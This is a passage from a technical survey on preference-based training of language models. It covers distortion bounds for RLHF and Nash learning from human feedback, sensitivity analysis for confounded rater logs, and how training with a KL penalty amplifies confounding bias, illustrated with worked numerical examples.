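with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst population, the learned policy gives people half the average utility they could have had.

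If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. When β is small, the relevant part of σ is nearly linear, so win rates reflect average utility well, but as β grows, strong and moderate preferences come to produce almost the same choices.

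The proof uses a population in which every response beats every other half the time. For example, at β = 5, suppose a fifth of raters assign utility 1 to one special response and 0 to the rest, while the other raters assign 0 to the special response and 0.1 to the rest. All the win rates are then about one half. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but a method that uses only win rates can do no better than guess which response is special.

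Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that raters prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy the developer allows.

The guarantee follows from how far σ can depart from a straight line. Let U be the average utility of a response or policy, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two responses,

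P(y beats z) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(z))

The same inequality holds for policies, so y can be the Nash policy and z the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against z, so the left side can't be negative. The ratio of the best average utility to the Nash policy's is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

RLHF has higher distortion. Without a penalty or limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the best possible distortion (an upper bound of 6.4 at β = 5). With a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a comparison are not chosen independently, distortion may be unbounded even for a fixed β. These results also apply to direct preference optimisation, which is equivalent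 to RLHF in this setting.

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the responses the policy can use. In an example with three responses, a, b and c, and β = 10, one rater in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time, compared with 0.022% for a) because a few raters strongly prefer it. If comparisons with c vastly outnumber the rest, the reward model scores b above a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, training shifts the policy towards b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's.

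Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to common practice. Distortion is also a worst-case measure. In the running example with β = 4.6, if each rater's least preferred answer has a utility of 0, technical answers have an average utility of 0.50 and plain ones 0.35. Choosing plain answers for their higher win rate lowers average utility by a factor of 1.4, while the best guarantee at that β is a factor of 2.3. Raising all of the lay raters' utilities by 0.39 would reduce the loss to a factor of 1.3 without changing anyone's choices. The ratio therefore depends on where each rater's zero lies, which can't be determined from comparisons.

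### Distortion and sensitivity bounds

Distortion and the earlier sensitivity bounds are both worst cases over what the data leave unknown. A sensitivity bound covers every confounder within the limit Γ. Distortion treats the population's win rates as known and is the worst case over every set of utilities that could have produced them, given β. Halpern and colleagues explicitly define it as a worst case over the reward profiles consistent with a given set of win rates. Distortion is a ratio between the value of the best policy and the value of the one a method chooses, whereas a sensitivity analysis gives a range for one policy's value.

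The sensitivity range and the distortion bound cover different errors. If the company randomises, Γ is 1 and the sensitivity range for a win rate shrinks to a point, but at β = 5 the best possible distortion is still 2.5. If instead choice probabilities rose linearly with utility, known win rates would determine the ranking by average utility. A log from the router could still give the wrong win rates, so the sensitivity range would remain wide.

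An analyst who estimates average reward from a confounded log has both problems, and they can partly cancel. With technical answers at 99% and 20%, the company's original router would produce win rates of 0.83 for technical answers and 0.76 for plain ones, which happens to match the ranking by average reward. Randomising would correct the win rates to 0.595 and 0.70, putting plain answers first even though technical answers have the higher average reward.

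### Asking each rater for more

Several comparisons from the same person can show whether a split vote comes from stable disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50% win rate could come from two opposed camps, from people who all waver, or from people who have no preference but must choose. Having raters judge the same pair twice separates the first two cases, because members of a camp repeat their answers, and letting raters abstain reveals the third.

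In the modified example, two random raters would disagree 48% of the time about whether a technical answer beats the reference, while one rater asked twice would give different answers only 17% of the time. The gap shows that raters' win rates vary around 0.595 with a standard deviation of 0.395. An analyst who also knew that the raters formed two groups of equal size could calculate the groups' win rates, 99% and 20%, and from those the average reward of 1.60. Without knowing this, two answers per rater aren't enough to determine the average reward. The calculation also assumes that raters' tastes stay the same and that they don't simply repeat an answer they remember. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data.

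Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to correct direct preference optimisation. They approximate the population's win rate by

σ(average reward difference) + ½ · σ″(average reward difference) · (variance of the difference between raters)

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The paired labels make it possible to estimate the variance. The correction works best when disagreement is mild. For technical answers in the modified example, the usual formula predicts a win rate of 0.83 from the average reward, and the corrected one predicts 0.42. The true figure is 0.595, so the correction overshoots.

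A developer who knows every type of rater and can get a judgment from each can calculate the average reward exactly. Suppose one expert and one lay rater judge each technical answer. The probability that both prefer it to the reference is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the probability that both reject it is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 3.21, and dividing by two, the number of rater types, gives the correct average reward of 1.60. The same calculation for plain answers gives 0.90.

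This works because multiplying the raters' odds adds their rewards, but it uses only the 21% of technical answers on which the two raters agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right policy must discard disagreements. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the models, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage. In a test on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium texts, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%.

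Asking each rater to choose among three responses can also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the raters have some set of tastes and half have exactly the opposite. Every pairwise comparison is then a tie, however strong the tastes are. With a third option, strength becomes visible. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and each step in length adds k to the reward of half the raters and subtracts k from that of the other half. The share who pick the medium response is

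1 / (1 + e^k + e^(−k))

This is a third if nobody cares about length, 24% at k = 1 and 5% at k = 3. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an existing econometrics theorem to show that one such choice per rater can identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited raters. The result requires that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, that raters choose according to the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, and that the features vary enough. The first condition may be the hardest to meet, because it is hard to say which features matter in a long answer.

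Response times could reveal strength of preference without any extra questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a rater's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly, with a drift v equal to the difference in utility between the two responses. The rater chooses when the leaning reaches b or −b. The probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), so the model agrees with Bradley–Terry on the choices alone. But stronger preferences also lead to faster choices. In the modified example, experts would take about half as long as lay raters to choose between a technical answer and the reference.

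Their estimator multiplies each choice (+1 or −1) by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. They prove that the estimator converges to the average utility difference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The developer doesn't need to know b in advance, because the distribution of response times determines it. If utilities are also weighted sums of known features, selecting the response with the highest estimated average utility gives a distortion of 1.

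The main assumption is that all raters have the same b, meaning that they are equally cautious. If experts were less cautious, the method would mistake their speed for strong preferences. Response time also depends on how long the two answers are and how fast the rater reads. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for differences in caution and for time spent on anything other than deciding.

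The test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The score measures how closely an estimate's direction matches that of the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences, and 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, adding response times raised the score from about 0.994 to 0.998. The gain is small because the ordinary method was already close, and the task is much simpler than judging chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though a website could easily do so.

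None of these methods removes confounding. For example, Chidambaram and colleagues also describe an algorithm that uses several comparisons from each rater to sort raters into types. But it assumes that prompts are unrelated to the rater's type, which is doubtful when users write their own prompts.

### Why win rate may be the better target

A developer can avoid the identification problem by defining value as a win rate. Saravanan and colleagues confirm that anonymous yes/no labels identify the population's overall preference between two responses, even when the labels reveal nothing about the kind of disagreement behind it. Shirali and colleagues favour average reward but accept that a reward function may not always exist and that some objectives may have to use choice probabilities instead.

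Win rates also have a substantive advantage, because they give each rater at most one vote and don't require comparing the strength of different people's feelings. The average reward of 1.60 treats experts' log-odds of 4.60 as a measure of how much they care, but people can also choose consistently because they read carefully or because the difference is obvious. If experts preferred technical answers 99.99% of the time instead of 99%, their reward would double, although only about one choice in a hundred would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

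Supporters of average utility can reply that the win rate gets the Pell Grant case wrong. They can also appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms for decisions under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify such sums. The theorem is a good argument for adding up utilities if we can measure them on a common scale, but it doesn't provide that scale. In the Pell Grant case, developers would learn more by finding out what happens to students who never hear about the grant than by estimating log-odds from their clicks.

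A win rate still requires a choice of opponent. In the modified example, plain answers do better against the reference, but technical answers narrowly win a direct comparison. If the company gives plain answers and is deciding whether to switch, it should randomise between the two styles and compare them directly. If it wants to track many models over several years, a fixed reference answer is more practical, but the resulting ranking may not predict which of two models people would choose if they saw both.

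## Whether the bounds stay informative for language-model responses

The company's log contains two kinds of answer, each seen by half the raters, but a language model can write an enormous number of responses to one prompt, and almost none of them will appear twice. For a single text, bounds that assume nothing about the confounder are uninformative. Bounds from the marginal sensitivity model stay informative for moderate values of Γ, but they require a win rate for each text, which nobody can measure. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have computed either kind of bound on preference data for language models, so the arguments for and against them rest on theory and small examples.

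### When each response is rare

The no-assumption range has width 1 − e, where e is the share of raters who saw the response. As e approaches zero, the range widens toward the interval from 0 to 1.

When a response is rare, its odds and its probability are nearly equal, so the limit in the marginal sensitivity model becomes

1/Γ ≤ p(y | x, u) / p(y | x) ≤ Γ

This is a limit on a density ratio, meaning how many times likelier the response is for raters with trait u than for raters in general. By Bayes' rule, it is also how over-represented those raters are among the people who saw the response. Setting e to zero in the closed-form range for a yes/no label gives

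max{μ/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − μ)} ≤ V ≤ min{Γμ, 1 − (1 − μ)/Γ}

For μ = 0.78, the bounds are 0.67 to 0.85 at Γ = 1.5, 0.56 to 0.89 at Γ = 2, and 0.20 to 0.95 at Γ = 4. If μ is above one half, the lower bound falls to 0.5 when Γ = 1/(2(1 − μ)), which is about 2.3 here. The table shows how the bounds change as the response becomes rarer.

| Share of raters who saw the response | No limit on Γ | Γ = 2 | Tipping point against the reference |
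|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.58 to 0.88 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.89 | 2.3 |
| Near zero | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.89 | 2.3 |

At Γ = 2, most of the widening happens before the share falls to 10%, so a response with a probability of one in a hundred has almost the same range as one with a probability of one in a trillion.

The tipping point drops from 3.5 to 2.3 because the scale changes, not because the conclusion is less robust. When half of all raters see a response, odds of 1/3.5 mean a 22% chance of seeing it, which is 44% of the average chance. For a rare response, a density ratio of 1/2.3 also means 44% of the average chance. In both cases, the conclusion fails once some raters are less than about half as likely as average to have seen the response.

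The strength of the router also changes with the scale. Suppose that each of the two styles consists of countless different texts, and that the router influences only the style. Experts are half of all raters but 80% of those who saw any given technical text, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio for lay raters is 0.4, so Γ must be 2.5 to allow for the router with single texts, compared with 4 for styles. At Γ = 2.5 the range is 0.45 to 0.91, slightly wider than the 0.49 to 0.86 for styles. A value of Γ that seems reasonable for a choice between two models therefore can't be applied unchanged to individual texts.

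### Texts that appear only once

The formula also uses the win rate μ. For a text judged only once, the observed win rate is 0 or 1, and the formula gives a single value. An analyst who applied it to 500 different technical texts, of which 390 won, would get 0.78 with no range. This result would look precise because each text had only one judgment.

A model has to share information between texts, and its errors carry over into the bounds. A reward model that memorises individual judgments predicts win rates too close to 0 and 1, which makes the range too narrow. One that gives every technical text a win rate of 0.78 leads to a wider range of 0.56 to 0.89 at Γ = 2. This range is still valid when some texts win more often than others, though it may not be sharp.

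Grouping texts by a feature is another way to share information. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, consider an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Few exact descriptions recur, and the instructor could not use the best one for every course. They therefore look for the feature of a description, such as formality, that has the largest effect on enrolment. Their method gives each description a score between ε and 1 − ε for how strongly it displays the feature, then compares average enrolment when the mix of descriptions shifts towards high or low scores. Keeping the scores away from 0 and 1 guarantees overlap.

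Grouping can also weaken the confounding. The density ratio for a group is a weighted average of the ratios for its texts, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user is a nurse and mentions it in an answer. That exact text might appear only for nurses, in which case no finite Γ is large enough. But if answers are grouped by formality, the share of formal answers might be nearly the same for nurses as for everyone else.

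An analyst who groups texts has to assume that those within a group are interchangeable, or that the new policy would mix them as the log did. Suppose technical answers in a fully randomised log are 80% concise and 20% detailed, and that concise ones win 65% of the time and detailed ones 40%. A new policy that gives only detailed technical answers would win 40% of the time. An analyst who recorded only "technical" would estimate the group's average of 60%, and both bounds would equal that figure because nothing was confounded. Wibisono and Wang avoid this error by studying shifts that reweight texts already in the data, so their results describe a changed mix of old texts, which may differ from what a newly trained model writes.

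Grouping can also hide confounding. If the router sent experts the more accurate technical answers, a limit on who saw technical answers would not account for the difference in accuracy. The analyst could divide the group further, but each division leaves fewer responses in each group and makes the win rates noisier.

It is also hard to separate one feature from the rest of the text. Technical answers, for example, may be longer and more cautious. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple estimates of a feature's effect can be badly biased because the same text carries both the feature and everything the analyst wants to hold fixed. They generate texts that vary in a chosen feature and remove the overlapping information from the control variables before estimating the effect. This correction doesn't address a rater's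 unrecorded expertise, which isn't in the text.

### Treating responses as points on a scale

Features such as length vary continuously. Statisticians have recently extended sensitivity analysis to treatments of this kind, usually with doses or incomes in mind.

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) extends both Rosenbaum's model and the marginal sensitivity model by replacing the single number Γ with a function of the two doses being compared. For preference data, an analyst could allow a confounder to distort the balance between answers of 100 and 1,000 words more than between answers of 100 and 110 words. With a single Γ, the limit for the most different answers would apply to every comparison. The method requires every dose to have a probability density above some minimum at every value of the recorded variables,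 which is a strong assumption if x is a whole prompt.

Jeffrey Zhang (2025) asks a narrower question in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*. The average derivative effect is the average change in the outcome when everyone's dose increases slightly. Zhang assumes the confounder changes the relative chance of two doses a and a′ by a factor of at most exp(γ · |a − a′|). The analysis requires overlap only between neighbouring doses.

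For a yes/no label with the same win rate μ at every length, confounding can bias the effect by at most γ · min(μ, 1 − μ) under Zhang's limits. Suppose answers of every length win about 78% of the time, and an extra hundred words appears to add 3 percentage points in the log. With γ = 0.1 per hundred words, the bias is at most 2.2 points, so longer answers still do better. The bias could cancel the estimated effect once γ reaches about 0.14, at which a confounder changes the relative chance of two answers a hundred words apart by about 15%. This result could support making answers slightly longer, but not replacing them with answers of a very different length, because the effect might change over that range.

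Assuming a limit on how quickly judgments change with the response removes the need for overlap. Junzhe Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, assumes that the average outcome for each hidden type of person changes by at most L per unit of distance between treatments. Zhang also assumes a limit on how quickly each type's chance of receiving a treatment changes. The resulting bounds are sharp and apply even to treatments that nobody in the data received.

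The first assumption is enough to bound the value in a simple example. Suppose half the raters saw 100-word answers, which won 76% of the time, and half saw 200-word answers, which won 78%. Suppose also that no type's win rate changes by more than 10 points per hundred words. If everyone had seen 300-word answers, the first half's win rate would have been between 56% and 96%, and the second half's between 68% and 88%. Averaging the two halves puts the value of 300-word answers between 0.62 and 0.92, however the company chose which raters saw which length.

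These bounds work well when the new policy only modestly changes what people already received, but they are less useful for choosing between technical and plain answers. Changing the style moves the experts' win rate by 30 points and the lay raters' by 50, so an analyst would have to allow changes of at least 50 points. The range for technical answers would then be 0.52 to 0.89, compared with 0.39 to 0.89 under no assumptions, so the upper end would stay about the same.

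For whole texts, the analyst also has to choose a measure of distance. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each annotator's reward changes smoothly with the distance between numerical representations of the responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, whose slope is never more than 1/4, this would also limit how fast win rates change with distance. But adding "not" to a medical answer can reverse its meaning. If the numerical representation places the two versions close together, the bound holds only if L is very large.

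### Pairs, overlap and extrapolation

When raters compare two responses from the logging system, the unit shown is a pair. Suppose the company's router drew the two responses independently for each rater. Experts would be 4 times as likely as lay raters to see a technical response in either position, but 16 times as likely to see two technical responses. Because the 80/20 routing is symmetrical, experts and lay raters would be equally likely to see one response of each style, so the router would not bias that comparison. An analyst should therefore limit Γ for pairs and let it vary with the kind of pair. A fixed reference answer simplifies the problem because only one side of the pair varies.

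Pairs also spread the data more thinly, since K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a model that learns each pair separately with a reward model that gives every response one score. In its example, with the same number of labels per pair, the separate model's bound on the largest error is greater by a factor of order √K, because the reward model uses all K − 1 comparisons that involve each response. The reward model has this advantage only if single scores can explain people's choices.

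Pooling also causes confounding to affect predictions for comparisons that nobody made. In the company's log, the rewards fitted to 0.78 and 0.76 predict that technical answers would beat plain ones 53% of the time. If each group follows the Bradley–Terry model, the true rate is 48%.

The formulas above also assume that the log has some coverage of what the new policy writes. Most language models give nearly every text a positive probability, so overlap may hold on paper even though no log of realistic size will include the text or anything like it. Suppose that 20% of a new policy's answers are of a kind the log doesn't contain, and the rest are technical answers like those in the log. At Γ = 2, treating each text as rare, the honest range is

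0.8 × (0.56 to 0.89) + 0.2 × (0 to 1) = 0.45 to 0.91

The bounds no longer show that the policy beats the reference. A reward model would still score the unfamiliar answers, for example with a score that implies a 78% win rate. Building a sensitivity range around that score would restore the narrower range of 0.56 to 0.89, but only by assuming that the reward model extrapolates correctly. Γ limits differences between people who saw a response and people who did not, so it does not limit errors about responses that nobody saw.

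### Conversations and repeated choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a confounder could shift the probability of every token by 1%, the shifts could multiply to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens, and the bounds would be worthless. An ordinary chat log doesn't work like this. Suppose a rater's trait affects only which model m answers, and each model then reads only the recorded prompt. The probability of a text is

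p(y | x, u) = Σ_m P(m | x, u) · p_m(y | x)

If the trait changes the probability of choosing each model by at most a factor of Γ, it changes the probability of every text by at most the same factor. This holds for texts of any length because the trait affects only the choice of model, not how the chosen model generates text.

If the model's input also includes a stored profile or an earlier chat that the log omits, the missing information can influence every token, and the density ratio for an exact text can be very large.

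Long conversations are harder because people may choose repeatedly whether to continue from the answer they like better, ask for another or switch models. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows with a small example how quickly the bias can grow. A hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is 1 or 0, and the actions have no effect. At each step, the odds of taking option 1 are twice as high for people whose outcome is 1 as for people whose outcome is 0. The true value of always taking option 1 is 0.5, but the estimate from an unlimited log would be 0.59 after one step, 0.85 after five and 0.97 after ten, because hardly anyone with an outcome of 0 takes option 1 ten times in a row.

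The company would have the same problem if raters chose the style at every turn. Suppose experts choose technical answers 80% of the time and lay raters 20%, and they judge the whole conversation at the end, with the usual win rates. Among raters whose answers have all been technical, experts make up 80% after one turn, 94% after two and 98% after three. The estimated value of always answering technically rises from 0.78 to 0.86 and then 0.89, while the true value stays at 0.60.

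If the limit on the density ratio is Γ at each turn, the limit for a whole conversation of T turns is Γ^T. The table applies this limit to conversations that won 78% of the time, treating each exact conversation as rare.

| Turns at which the confounder acts | Combined limit if Γ = 1.5 per turn | Range for the value | Tipping point per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 to 0.85 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.51 to 0.90 | 1.51 |
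| 3 | 3.4 | 0.26 to 0.93 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.10 to 0.97 | 1.18 |

Three confounded choices are enough to make the bounds uninformative even at a modest Γ. Dropping the limit on Γ doesn't help. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only the limits on the reward to derive a worst-case lower bound for sequences of decisions, much as Manski does for one decision. Only 26% of the company's three-turn conversations would be technical throughout, so this kind of reasoning would place the policy's value anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.97.

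An analyst can get narrower bounds by showing that the confounder affected only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues study this case because, in many settings, an expert makes a first decision partly for unrecorded reasons and then follows a standard protocol. In their simulation of sepsis treatment, hidden illnesses affect whether patients receive antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment depends on recorded measurements. The simulated confounding had a strength of 5. Their bounds could separate the policies with and without initial antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler method that applied the worst-case factor to every outcome. They warn that after about ten steps, too few records follow the new policy closely enough to evaluate it.

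The structure is similar when someone chooses an assistant once and then talks to it. The first choice may depend on unrecorded tastes, but the assistant's later answers depend on the transcript, which is in the log. How informative the bounds are depends on how many times an unrecorded trait influenced which answer appeared. That may be only once in a conversation of twenty turns, but it could be more if the interface lets the user pick between answers at every turn.

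Another restriction, used by Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, is that the confounder at each step depends on the past only through the current recorded state. In the coin-toss example, the hidden coin would be tossed anew at every step. If the outcome were the average of the tosses, always choosing option 1 would appear to be worth 0.59 after ten steps, the same as after one. This assumption lets Bruns-Smith and Zhou compute worst-case values backwards from the last step under the marginal sensitivity model.

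A passing distraction might fit this assumption, but a rater's profession would not. Analysts can often tell the two apart from the data, because older history should not improve predictions based on the current state if the confounder has no memory. In the company's case, raters whose last two answers were both technical would get another technical answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% for those who got a plain answer and then a technical one. This pattern indicates a persistent trait. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest adding some history to the recorded state, and advise analysts to collect better measurements if a persistent trait is the main concern and the test fails.

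### What training does with the error

So far the policy has been fixed. Training chooses a policy by using the same confounded data, so it tends to favour the responses whose rewards the confounder has inflated most. For a KL penalty with constant τ, the best policy for a fitted reward r has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

An error of δ in the difference between two rewards therefore multiplies the odds of one response over the other by exp(δ/τ). With τ = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

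Suppose the reference policy gives technical and plain answers equally often. The rewards fitted to the company's observed win rates of 0.78 and 0.76 are their log-odds, 1.266 and 1.153. Dividing the difference of 0.113 by 0.1 gives 1.13, so the trained policy gives technical answers σ(1.13) = 76% of the time. Its estimated value is 0.76 × 0.78 + 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.775, but its true value is 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.624.

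| Policy | Share of technical answers | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.770 | 0.650 |
| Trained with τ = 1 | 53% | 0.771 | 0.647 |
| Trained with τ = 0.1 | 76% | 0.775 | 0.624 |
| Trained with τ = 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.780 | 0.600 |

Each reduction in τ raises the estimated value and lowers the true value. With τ = 0.1, a policy based on rewards fitted to the true win rates would have given technical answers only 1% of the time and had a value of 0.699. Loghmani calls this kind of failure "Causal Goodhart", after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise it. Held-out judgments from the same router would not reveal the error.

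A sensitivity analysis of the trained policy can use the ranges already calculated for the two styles. At Γ = 2 the range for the policy's value is 0.66 to 0.83, which excludes the true value because the router exceeds that limit. At Γ = 4 the range is 0.48 to 0.86. Training has not made the range noticeably wider, but it has moved the policy towards the worse style.

The KL penalty limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the reference policy, whatever the value of Γ. By a standard inequality, the true win rates of two policies can't differ by more than √(KL/2). The divergence here is 0.14 at τ = 0.1, so the trained policy's win rate can be at most 0.26 below the reference policy's, and it is actually 0.026 below. When the divergence is 2 or more, the inequality doesn't limit the difference at all. Divergence adds up across the tokens of a response, so a language model can reach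 that level without changing much at any one token.

### Robust training against other errors

Several training methods are described as robust or pessimistic, but most were designed for errors that behave differently from those caused by confounding, so they don't necessarily protect against it.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) subtracts a penalty κ from each response's estimated reward before computing the policy. The penalty is largest for responses that raters rarely compared with others. In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, the penalty raised the return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced violations of the safety constraint by 73%. On HH-RLHF, reweighting an already trained model left its accuracy at 58%.

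In the company's log, raters compared each style with the reference 500 times, so the two penalties are equal and cancel out, and the policy still gives 76% technical answers. With a million judgments, both penalties would be close to zero, though the confounding would be just as strong. Bruns-Smith and Zhou make the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where the usual pessimism is based on statistical uncertainty.

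The penalty could instead come from a sensitivity model, but subtracting it from each response separately may not help. At Γ = 2, the worst-case win rates are 0.67 for technical answers and 0.64 for plain ones. Training on the log-odds of these rates with τ = 0.1 yields 79% technical answers, slightly more than before. Penalizing each response separately has the same weakness as choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value.

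*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses another common concern, wrong labels. It gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded label matches the true preference. It assumes that most labels are correct and reduces the weight of the minority that don't fit. In the running example every rater reports a real preference, so every w should be 1 and the method has nothing to correct. The method might even increase the bias. Technical answers lost 110 judgments, and 70 of those came from the lay raters whom the router had already made scarce. Giving such losses less weight would push the estimate for technical answers above 0.78.

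*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case over a set of possible preference probabilities. The method improved robustness to noisy preferences in standard tests and in a mobile health programme for mothers. In principle, a set that included both 0.78 and 0.60 for technical answers would cover the router's effect. But the analyst would have to decide how large to make the set, and couldn't tell from the amount of disagreement in the labels how strongly raters' traits affected what they saw. With a sensitivity model, the analyst at least makes that decision in terms of the process that caused the bias.

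The doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues protects against a misspecified preference model or reference policy, provided that the other is correct. But if the log is confounded, the estimate can be wrong for the whole population even when the preference model perfectly fits the observed labels and the reference policy perfectly matches the observed responses.

### Applications so far

*Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) lists machine-learning applications of sensitivity models to policy learning, survival analysis, audits of algorithmic fairness and prediction intervals for individual treatment effects, but none to human preferences between language-model responses. The methods for continuous treatments are the closest fit for such data, but researchers tested them on problems such as second-hand smoke, parental income and petrol prices.

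The closest work on language models is by Jin and Syrgkanis, who use the same kind of confounded log but estimate a single value instead of a range. They combine the log with a small randomised experiment and a simulator that reruns each candidate model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how people judge outputs when they have not chosen the model themselves, and the simulator shows which outputs each model would produce. Together these determine the models' values, so the confounded log only reduces estimation error.

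Replaying the models avoids dividing by the tiny probability of a long text, but the experiment must still cover the kinds of output the simulator produces. The theorem applies only to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the outputs continue to depend on the user's hidden state.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several estimators on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. The summaries were real, but a language model scored them and the researchers simulated the confounding. For each article, they measured how far the model an estimator recommended fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised judgments and 2,000 confounded ones, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the randomised judgments alone and 0.0128 using an estimator that pooled both. With 200 randomised judgments, using them alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

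## How strong the confounding is likely to be

The useful bounds for language-model responses depend on Γ. At Γ = 2 the range for technical answers in the running example excludes their true value of 0.60, and at Γ = 4 it no longer shows whether they beat the reference. The log fits both values of Γ equally well, so an analyst needs some other reason to prefer one. Hess and colleagues mention three common approaches, which are using knowledge of the field, using rules of thumb based on the data, and reporting the tipping point instead of choosing a value of Γ. A company can also compare its log with randomised judgments.

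### Comparing the hidden trait with recorded ones

A popular rule of thumb, called benchmarking or calibration, is to drop a recorded trait from the analysis and see how much the odds of treatment change. Kallus and Zhou recommend the version in Hsu and Small's *Calibrating Sensitivity Analyses to Observed Covariates in Observational Studies* (2013). The analyst then judges whether an unrecorded trait could matter as much as, say, age or gender.

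Suppose the company had recorded whether each rater pays for the service and which device they use. Experts are more likely to pay and to use a computer, but the router still uses only profession. Each group in the table has 250 raters.

| Raters | Technical answers shown | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying, computer | 170 | 68% | 2.13 |
| Paying, phone | 140 | 56% | 1.27 |
| Free, computer | 110 | 44% | 0.79 |
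| Free, phone | 80 | 32% | 0.47 |

Without the payment record, an analyst would see only that 280 of the 500 computer users got technical answers, for odds of 1.27. The odds for paying computer users are 1.67 times as high. No group's odds change by a larger factor, so payment gives a benchmark of Γ = 1.67. Leaving the device out of the record instead of payment gives a benchmark of 1.30.

An analyst who assumed that no hidden trait matters more than payment would set Γ to 1.67. Calculating the range within each group and averaging gives 0.67 to 0.81 for technical answers, which excludes the true value of 0.60. Dropping both traits together gives a benchmark of 2.13 and a range of 0.62 to 0.83, which still excludes the true value.

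The benchmark fails because payment and device only loosely track profession. Lay raters who pay and use a computer have odds of 0.25 of seeing a technical answer, while the nominal odds for their group are 2.13. The marginal sensitivity model would therefore need Γ = 8.5, up from 4 when the log recorded no traits, even though adjusting for payment and device slightly reduces the bias, moving the estimate from 0.78 to 0.75. Γ rises because it must cover the largest departure from the nominal odds, and lay raters are now a minority in a group that mostly sees technical answers.

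*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that benchmarking under the marginal model assumes that omitting the hidden confounder causes the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded trait. It recommends benchmarking mainly when researchers already have a good idea what drives the assignment, and warns that a benchmark can't rule out hidden confounders. Someone who knew that the company routed people by profession, for example, would not have treated payment as a fair comparison.

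McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build the comparison into the sensitivity model itself. They assume that

U ≤ k · M

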